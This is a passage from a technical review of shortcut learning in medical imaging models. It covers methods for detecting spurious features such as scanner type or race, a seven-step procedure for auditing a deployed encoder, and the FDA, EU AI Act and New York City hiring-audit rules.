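Clinical knowledge can help identify some unlabelled shortcuts. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray suggests the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a network by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. A radiologist would think to check for drains, but some features are invisible even to radiologists.

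### Features that people cannot see

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally assumed did not show it. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, and 0.81 on mammograms.

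Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build at most 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which include the bones, left the AUROC for Black patients at about 0.95. Networks still did well after a filter removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray. In most cases, networks did almost as well with one ninth of the picture. The team could not isolate any feature responsible.

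Other kinds of scan may behave differently. According to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well between institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from known confounders.

One kind of experiment measures how well a network can recover a recorded attribute from images. A high score means that the attribute is available in the images as a shortcut, but it does not show that a diagnostic model has learned to use it. Researchers also cannot run the experiment for an attribute missing from the records.

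### What a successful probe leaves open

Probing a diagnostic model's representation gives more direct evidence about whether it depends on spurious features. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images all encode age, race and sex.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that such a result may mean little. They froze four encoders and trained a new last layer on each to predict race from CheXpert images. The table gives the AUROC for telling each racial group from the other two.

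| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The encoder trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it cannot have learned to use race in a diagnosis. Even random weights preserve some information from the image. An auditor should therefore expect leakage from almost any encoder, whether or not it has learned a shortcut.

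Glocker and colleagues compare this probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, but a linear probe does not have perfect sensitivity. In the earlier example, where Z has the same mean on both scanners but a wider spread on the portable one, a linear probe for the scanner has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Yet a classifier that diagnoses disease whenever Z exceeds 1.57 flags 30% of patients on the portable scanner and 6% of those on the fixed one.

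To look for actual use of race, Glocker and colleagues added three checks:

- **Resampling the test set.** They gave the racial groups equal size and similar ages and disease rates. On CheXpert, the differences between groups in the "no finding" prediction disappeared. For pleural effusion a difference remained, as the model detected 72% of cases in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients.
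- **Training on several tasks at once.** A network that learned to predict disease, sex and race together was about as good at detecting disease as one that learned only disease. This suggests that race and sex added little useful information.
- **Plotting the representation.** They reduced Z to its main directions of variation. In the network trained on all three tasks, disease varied mostly along one direction, and sex and race along others.

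They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but statistical tests showed some association between race and the models' outputs. They also warn that people can miss weak relationships when inspecting plots by eye.

### Confidence at different depths

A probe can also show where in the network a prediction forms. Boland and colleagues trained networks on images with artificial shortcuts. Noise covering the whole image affected the early layers, while a red square affected the later ones.

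Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They froze its image encoder and attached 17 linear classifiers at successive depths, each trained to predict the disease. They then compared groups of patients by the classifiers' confidence, meaning how far the predicted probability was from 0.5.

In the first test, the disease was pneumothorax and the suspected shortcut was a drain. Confidence stayed low for all groups until the thirteenth of the encoder's sixteen blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax. For patients without it, confidence stayed below 0.25 but was higher for those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues take the late divergence as a sign of a localised shortcut.

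The evidence is weak, because a network that recognises the disease itself in its later layers could produce a similar rise. The description of confidence also suggests that it ignores direction, so a firm "yes" and a firm "no" would have the same value. In that case, the higher value for patients with a drain but no pneumothorax would not show whether the drain moved the prediction towards "yes" or "no".

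In a Spanish dataset with X-ray machines from two manufacturers, the pneumothorax curves rose at the third block, which would fit a shortcut based on image noise. But only 4 test images from one manufacturer showed a pneumothorax, and that manufacturer's images also contain a letter "R" in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from the curves whether the shortcut is diffuse or localised.

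The method also depends on correct records of the suspected shortcut. Another network had supplied the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax. When the researchers examined five images labelled "no drain", they found a drain in three. A certificate computed from such labels would bound leakage of the faulty label, but leakage of the drain itself could be higher.

### Changing how much the model encodes

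Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how much information about age a network encoded and measured the effect on its predictions. They trained networks to detect a finding on chest X-rays and added a second output that predicted the patient's age. During training, they multiplied this output's influence on the encoder by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the encoder store more information about age, and a negative one makes it store less, as in adversarial training. They trained 125 models, using 25 factors with 5 random seeds each.

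For each model, they trained a linear probe to predict age and recorded its average error in years. They also measured unfairness, which they defined as how steeply the true and false positive rates change with age. This measure relates to conditional invariance because it compares patients with the same disease status. An unfairness of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10% per decade of age.

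If a model uses age as a shortcut, versions that store less about age should be fairer, so the rank correlation between the age error and unfairness should be negative. The table shows the results for pleural effusion and for acne in a skin-image model. The pleural effusion results include two datasets that Brown and colleagues made by dropping selected cases.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation | p-value |
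|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages matched | About 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The effusion models also show that the amount of age encoding alone is a poor guide to unfairness. Among models that encoded age to a similar degree, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, average unfairness was 0.0016 for those trained on matched ages and 0.0384 for those trained on the widened age gap. Performance therefore varied by 1.6% and 47% per decade of age, respectively.

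Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main reason the skin model performs unequally. The acne result supports this less strongly than their conclusion suggests, because its correlation is close to the one that counted as detecting a shortcut in the original effusion data. A study with more models might have found a significant effect.

Shortcut testing requires a recorded attribute and a way to retrain the model many times, so a hospital could not apply it to a finished commercial product. It also fails if varying the training factor does not change the model's encoding of the attribute over a wide enough range. The test shows whether a shortcut is statistically present in the training set-up, but does not measure how strong it is.

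### Editing the image

Checking counterfactual invariance requires pairs of images that differ only in S, which an image editor can approximate. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combines a generator of synthetic chest X-rays with a general image editor. The user supplies a real X-ray and a short text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass", and gets back an X-ray of the same patient with the finding added.

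Two radiology readers examined 800 edited images, made from 100 normal X-rays with eight prompts each, and judged 93% to be realistic. Six of the eight requested findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared less reliably, so Cooke and colleagues dropped them. The readers saw no real images for comparison, which may have inflated the realism score.

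The researchers then tested four published models that detect many diseases at once. They used the editor to add one finding to a normal X-ray and recorded how far the predictions for the other findings moved, in percentiles of the model's usual scores. Every model changed its predictions for findings the researchers had not asked the editor to add. ElixrB's predictions of pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ had the smallest changes overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 points.

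Some of these changes may be correct. When the prompt asked for edema, 92% of the edited images also showed an enlarged heart, so a perfect detector would report both. For the other prompts, an unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of images. Reporting the median change reduces this problem, because a perfect detector's median change is zero if fewer than half the images contain an extra finding. But the editor may also alter details that human readers cannot see, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of those details from that of the finding.

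Edited images have an advantage over a probe because they do not require records of S. But the auditor still has to name the feature, and the editor has to be able to draw it. Cooke and colleagues report that the prompts must be short and describe clearly defined findings, so the method as published could not test for a particular scanner's noise pattern.

### Comparing heat maps across a dataset

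Attribution methods produce a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. People usually inspect these maps one at a time, which is slow and works only for shortcuts they can recognise. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) turned this inspection into a statistical test called OSCAR.

The test compares three networks. One is the diagnostic model under examination. Another predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex, and the last is a diagnostic model trained on data in which disease and sex are roughly unrelated. The procedure has four steps:

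1. Compute a heat map from each network for every test image.
2. Divide the image into regions and rank them by their average importance.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Subtract whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict from the other two rankings, and correlate what is left.

A high correlation means that the examined model differs from the balanced one by relying on the regions that reveal sex. To get a p-value, Achara and colleagues shuffle the regions 10,000 times and count how often a shuffle gives a correlation at least as strong.

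They tested models trained on data with strong planted correlations. One dataset had 10,000 chest X-rays, with only 25 images in each rare combination of effusion and sex. The measured correlations were 0.76 to 0.92 for the chest X-rays, 0.85 to 0.97 for hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. As the training data became more balanced, the measured correlation fell towards zero on the X-rays and became negative on the photographs. The results of a linear probe barely changed. On one type of network, its AUROC for sex on the X-rays was 0.924 for the most biased model and 0.909 for the balanced one.

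The researchers also used the maps to reduce the influence of suspect regions. On the photographs, this raised one network's accuracy in the worst group from 21% to 75%. Randomly shifted maps left it at 21%, which is good evidence that the regions mattered. On the X-rays, the same network improved only from 26% to 30%, possibly because effusion does not always appear in the same place.

The p-values can be too small, which makes chance agreement look rarer than it is. For a common network such as ResNet50, the heat map starts as a 7 × 7 grid of values, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. When the enlarged map is divided into about 200 regions, many neighbouring regions have nearly the same value, but shuffling treats all the regions as interchangeable.

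OSCAR also requires recorded values of the attribute, images that line up with one another, and heat maps that reflect what the network uses. It tests the dataset as a whole, so it may miss a shortcut that affects only a small group of patients.

### When explanations miss the shortcut

Heat maps have a poor record with unknown shortcuts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted artefacts in training images and confirmed that the models relied on them. They then tested heat maps, methods that measure a model's sensitivity to a concept, and methods that rank training examples by influence. All three were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially with artefacts that were not plainly visible, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also indicated reliance on artefacts that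 a model did not use.

An experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows one reason for the failures. A network trained to tell sheep from cows on images with a planted patch often misclassified sheep as cows when the patch was missing. The heat map for such an error highlighted the sheep and could not highlight the patch, which was not in the picture. Finding the cause required tracing the prediction back to particular regions of the training images.

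At least one paper has replied directly. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims in its full title that some explanations may be effective after all. It proposes scoring any type of explanation on its ability to reveal an unknown shortcut, by comparing explanations from models with and without one. This could help a researcher choose between explanation methods, but a hospital rarely has a version of its model that it knows to be free of the shortcut, and building one, as OSCAR does, requires knowing which attribute to balance.

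### Searching without a candidate

Probes, shortcut testing, edited images and OSCAR all start from a feature that somebody has named. A few methods generate the candidates themselves. SpRAy, one of the older ones, clusters the heat maps of many images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that each cluster can reveal a distinct strategy the model has learned. A person then has to interpret the clusters, so SpRAy has the same weakness as other heat-map methods when a shortcut is invisible.

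More recent methods automate the naming. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a method that relies on audio language models and looks for concepts that recur in explanations of a classifier's predictions. The researchers planted five spurious correlations, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three and raised no false alarms. For the fourth, it reported a continuous sound when the true shortcut was wind. Three out of four is encouraging but compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

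Automatic methods also need a rule for deciding which features are spurious. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) counts a feature in an image model as spurious if the model relies on it to recognise a class but the feature rarely occurs with that class in an unbiased environment. The first invented hospital is not such an environment, because the portable scanner accompanies 95% of cases of the disease there. A search that used only that hospital's images would treat the scanner as a normal part of the disease.

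*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, uses a much broader rule. It selects an attribute as a candidate shortcut if the attribute's presence changes the probability of a label, and a second stage tests whether the model relies on it. At the invented hospital, the rule would select both the scanner, which raises the probability of disease from 50% to 95%, and the shadow on the lung, which raises it to 90%. The second stage would not remove the shadow, because a good diagnostic model relies on it.

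### Why no list is complete

A single positive result is enough to add a feature to the list if it holds up on fresh data. A search that finds nothing covers only the features it could test, such as recorded attributes, findings that an editor can draw, or sounds that a language model can describe. A limit on I(X;Z) would cover every feature of the image, but a limit high enough for a useful encoder would still allow the representation to carry at least one bit about the scanner.

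If the hospital has recorded other candidate features, the auditor can test them with only a small increase in the margin. Suppose ten yes-or-no features each divide 20,000 images evenly. For all ten certificates to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, the auditor can allow each a failure risk of 0.5%. The margin in the direct comparison then rises from 0.017 to 0.023.

Separate certificates for each feature do not cover combinations of features. An encoder that outputs 1 for men on the portable scanner and women on the fixed one, and 0 for everyone else, would pass a test for scanner and a test for sex, even though its output depends on the combination of the two. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations of values, so a dataset of about 20,000 images would have an average of only about 20 for each combination.

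An auditor also cannot solve the problem by testing for every possible feature, because a useful encoder has to depend on something. Even if a code has only ten values, they can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and each split defines a yes-or-no feature of the X-ray that the code reveals completely. Deciding which of these features are signs of disease and which are shortcuts takes knowledge from outside the sample, as Lin and colleagues proved for methods that try to infer environments. Radiologists could examine the X-rays behind each value, but they would probably not notice if two values differed mainly in the patients' race.

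## Auditing a deployed model

A developer that certifies its own encoder chooses which shortcut to test for, which data to use and when to stop testing. A hospital that buys the model may want someone else to make those choices, such as its own staff, a regulator or an independent firm. The audit has seven steps.

| Step | Access the auditor needs | Labels the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the shortcuts and the population | A description of the training data | None |
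| 2. Choose marginal or conditional invariance | Knowledge of who will use the representation | None |
| 3. Freeze the encoder | The weights, or a fingerprint of them | None |
| 4. Draw data that the developer has not used | Hospital records | S, and Y for conditional invariance |
| 5. Compute a certificate, or report that none is possible | Z for every sampled image | The same |
| 6. Test performance with the correlation reversed | The model's predictions | S and Y |
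| 7. Repeat after updates | Notice of every change | As for steps 4 to 6 |

### Before the auditor draws any data

The history of the training data often shows where shortcuts could arise. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced a common way of building COVID-19 detectors. All 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection and all 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. An auditor who knew this could name the image's source as a shortcut without running the model. They would also know that the dataset has no images with a rare combination of source and disease, so steps 5 and 6 would need other images.

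An auditor can also test the training images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one kind of shortcut. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative images, a diagnostic model could use the same shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the label in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts.

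The auditor should choose the type of invariance, the confidence level and the pass mark before seeing any results. A good model can fail if the wrong choice is made, as the shadow-only encoder would under a marginal test at the first invented hospital.

Freezing the encoder means fixing everything between the image file and the representation Z, including resizing, cropping, rounding and added noise. The auditor can store a cryptographic hash of the encoder's files, and a few test images with their outputs, to check later that the hospital runs the same version. If a vendor gives access only to predictions, the auditor can certify the predictions but not the representation.

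### Fresh data, used once

Public image collections are a poor choice for step 4 because the developer may have trained on them. A hospital's own records are safer, but images from one patient are not independent of one another. Among the chest X-rays used in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center came from only 30,805 patients. An auditor who treated these images as independent would get a margin of error about half as wide as the number of patients justifies. Sampling one image per patient avoids this.

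A large dataset can still have too few cases for a conditional certificate. The Indiana University network supplied 3,807 images, of which 39 showed pneumonia. Even if those 39 had come evenly from two types of scanner, the direct comparison among patients with pneumonia would have a margin of more than 0.43.

Repeated testing on one dataset can let an encoder pass when it should fail. Suppose a developer submits 20 encoders that all leak slightly too much, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The developer could also use each reported certificate to adjust the next encoder, which would gradually fit the encoders to the audit sample.

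The simplest remedy is to draw a new sample for every attempt. If data are scarce, the auditor can reuse one sample, but must report only "pass" or "fail", stop at the first pass and divide the 5% risk by the maximum number of attempts. This works because the developer learns only that earlier attempts failed, so the sample cannot influence the design of the next encoder. Allowing ten attempts widens the margin only as much as certifying ten features at once. The method is invalid if the auditor also reveals the numerical result.

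### When the records do not show the shortcut

Hospitals often have no record of S, or an incomplete one. Only two of the six chest X-ray collections in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* include patients' race. Of the 42,396 X-rays that Zech and colleagues had from Mount Sinai Hospital, 2,822 had no label for whether the scanner was portable.

Dropping the images without a label limits the certificate to patients with complete records. The possible error depends on the size of the smaller group. At Mount Sinai, 31,838 images had the label "portable", which leaves 7,736 from other scanners. If all 2,822 unlabelled images were also from other scanners, they would make up 27% of that group. The true distance could then be as high as 0.27 even if the distance among the labelled images were zero. To be safe, the auditor would have to add 0.27 to the certificate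 or find the missing labels.

Incorrect scanner labels also make leakage look smaller than it is. Suppose the two scanners are equally common and 10% of the labels on each are wrong at random. Each recorded group then contains 90% images from the right scanner and 10% from the other, so the recorded distance between the groups is only 80% of the true one. A certified limit of 0.10 on the recorded distance would therefore mean a limit of 0.125 on the true distance. This correction is valid only if the error rate is known and the errors are unrelated to the image.

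### If no certificate is possible

For most continuous neural encoders, the auditor will have to report that no certificate is possible. A successful probe can still prove that the encoder leaks the spurious feature. The auditor could then ask the developer to round the representation to a finite code or permanently add noise to it. If the hospital needs only a diagnosis, the auditor can certify the predictions instead of the representation.

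If a probe fails to find that the model depends on a spurious feature, the auditor should not report this as a pass. The auditor should report which probes they tried and on how many images.

### What changes at a new hospital

A certificate covers the population that supplied the sample, but a limit on how much the population changes can extend it. Suppose the distribution of Z on each scanner moves by at most e in total variation between the first hospital and the second. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the new distance D′ satisfies

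D′ ≤ e + D + e = D + 2e

The certified limit therefore grows by at most 2e. If it was 0.10 and e is 0.05, the limit at the second hospital is 0.20, and the highest possible balanced accuracy for identifying the scanner rises from 55% to 60%.

A formula that gave a smaller value could understate the distance at the second hospital. Suppose a code has two values, and at the first hospital its value is 1 for 60% of patients on the portable scanner and 50% of those on the fixed one. If the shares at the second hospital are 65% and 45%, each scanner's distribution has moved by 0.05, and the distance between the two distributions has doubled from 0.10 to 0.20.

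The hard part is finding e. Monitoring the overall distribution of codes without recording the scanner can miss the change completely. Suppose that at the first hospital the code is 1 for half the patients on either scanner, so D is 0. At the second hospital, half the patients are on each scanner, and the code is 1 for everyone on the portable scanner and nobody on the fixed one. D is now 1, but the overall share of ones is still 50%.

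To estimate e properly, the auditor needs Z and S for images from both hospitals, and can use those data to compute a new certificate instead. Suppose the encoder has ten codes that leak no information about the scanner, nothing has changed between the hospitals, and the auditor has 10,000 images from each scanner at each hospital. A typical upper limit on each scanner's shift is about 0.036. Adding both limits to the original certificate of about 0.03 gives 0.11, while a new certificate computed from only the second hospital's images would be about 0.03.

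The formula is therefore more useful for planning than for certifying. For example, a hospital that tolerates a distance of 0.10 and has a certificate of 0.04 can accept a shift of up to 0.03 on each scanner.

The same formula applies to conditional invariance within each disease group, where e excludes changes in how often each scanner appears with the disease.

### How models have performed elsewhere

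An early study by Zech and colleagues showed that a model can perform worse at a new hospital. They trained a network to detect pneumonia using images from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the NIH, where 1.2% did. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the combined test data, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.815 at Indiana, which was not used in training. Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined data. Other networks correctly identified whether an image came from the NIH or Mount Sinai more than 99.9% of the time, so a high score on pooled data can come largely from telling the hospitals apart.

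To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that all had the same overall rate of pneumonia, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well at Indiana as on new data from the training hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the network improved on the training hospitals' data but did significantly worse at Indiana than on that data. Because the researchers controlled the correlation between hospital and pneumonia, this experiment is better evidence of a shortcut than the fall in the first network's score.

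DeGrave and colleagues found that their COVID-19 detectors lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. Simpler networks did no better. Detectors trained on the Spanish data, where positive and negative images came from the same region, also scored high on similar images and low elsewhere. Swapping the letters that mark left and right on the film between positive and negative images changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size.

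They also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a detector might use either and still do well at the new hospital. An auditor needs test data in which the shortcut isn't correlated with the diagnosis, and data from another hospital doesn't always meet that requirement.

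Fairness may transfer to new data less reliably than accuracy does. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* trained 3,456 models on one US collection of chest X-rays and tested them on five others. Models that were more accurate on the original data were generally more accurate on the new data. But the correlation between fairness gaps on the original and new data ranged from 0.98, for pleural effusion and age, to −0.50, for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. It was negative for five of the 16 pairs of disease and attribute.

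In one example, a model for recognising healthy X-rays had almost the same false positive rate for women and men on the original data. At another hospital, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so the model missed disease in women more often.

Across 42 settings, choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps on new data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. This supports measuring leakage in an audit. However, leakage was measured with a linear probe, so the result does not show that the chosen models were invariant. The study also compared representations between datasets, using maximum mean discrepancy with a permutation test. That test can show that the distributions differ, but it does not give the value of e in the bound above.

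More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found strong results on internal data, but specificity fell by up to 24% on external data, although sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* cites an MRI model that did worse on scanners not made by GE.

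Performance can also fall within one hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUROC was 0.76 on the first set, collected up to February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, whose collection continued until January 2022. An audit can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

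### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many diagnostic models as medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them by a route that requires the device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. To show this, manufacturers compare the intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing of the two devices.

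Updates matter most for step 7. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will assess them, and then make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A certificate for the original encoder does not cover an updated one, so a hospital would need notice of each change. A manufacturer could include a leakage limit among the plan's tests, but the guidance is not binding.

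The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, is still a draft. The agency put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the agency's expectations of developers, including validation across representative populations, early attention to bias and monitoring after release. A developer could meet these expectations by measuring performance, without establishing a limit on what Z reveals about any feature.

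In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on generative AI devices. The ideas in its discussion paper include periodic re-testing after release and tests of how well a device generalises, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no current expectations.

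The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the subject but does not require invariance. As adopted in 2024, it treats AI as high-risk when the AI is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to reflect the geographical and functional setting where people will use the system. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life.

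An unusual scanner mix could breach the duty to use representative data, and a shortcut could breach the duty of robustness. Neither article mentions statistical independence or limits leakage. But Article 10 helps with missing labels by allowing developers to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

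### An outside audit of hiring tools

Under Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects in each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and in each combination of these categories. The auditor then divides each share by the highest share to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75 and the demographic parity distance is 0.10. The calculation needs only the tool's outputs and the candidates' categories, so the auditor does not have to examine the representation.

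A limit on total variation distance would not guarantee a good impact ratio. With a distance of 0.10, a tool could select 10% of men and no women, which makes the ratio zero. For tools that select few people, a certificate would have to be much tighter to be informative.

The law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' records, even though its own applicants may differ. The ratio measures marginal dependence in past selections and comes with no upper confidence limit, so a satisfactory result does not certify the tool.

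### Stress tests or certificates

Step 6 arguably makes step 5 unnecessary. A stress test with the correlation reversed measures errors that affect patients, and it works for continuous encoders that no finite sample can certify. Leakage is a poor guide to harm, since even a network with random weights leaks some information about patients' race.

For one fixed classifier and one named shortcut, a stress test can also provide a guarantee of its own. Suppose the auditor measures the error rate separately for each combination of disease and scanner. At another hospital, the overall error rate is

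Σ P(Y=y, S=s) × error rate for (y, s)

This average of the four error rates cannot exceed the largest one, however strongly scanner and disease are correlated. For the classifier that follows the shadow, all four rates are 10%. In a random sample of 20,000 images from the first invented hospital, each rare combination has about 500 images. If the classifier is wrong on 50 in each, exact limits that hold for all four combinations with 95% confidence show that the largest error rate is at most about 13.4%. The classifier that follows the scanner is wrong on every image in the rare combinations, which reveals the shortcut.

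Like a conditional certificate, this guarantee assumes that images within each combination look the same at both hospitals. Both also need labels for S and Y and don't cover unidentified shortcuts.

Supporters of certificates can reply that a stress test covers only the classifier tested. A hospital may adjust the threshold at which the model reports disease. Zech and colleagues, for example, set a separate threshold for each test set to detect 95% of pneumonia cases. Four error rates measured at one threshold do not limit the errors at another. A conditional certificate for a ten-level risk score limits, at every threshold, how far the error rates can differ between scanners. This difference between a stress test and a certificate matters more for a shared encoder, because another hospital may train a new last layer that relies on the scanner.

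The reply is weaker for a product that has a fixed threshold and whose users never receive Z. For such a product, the stress test gives a more relevant number from the same images, and the auditor can run it even when step 5 produces no certificate.
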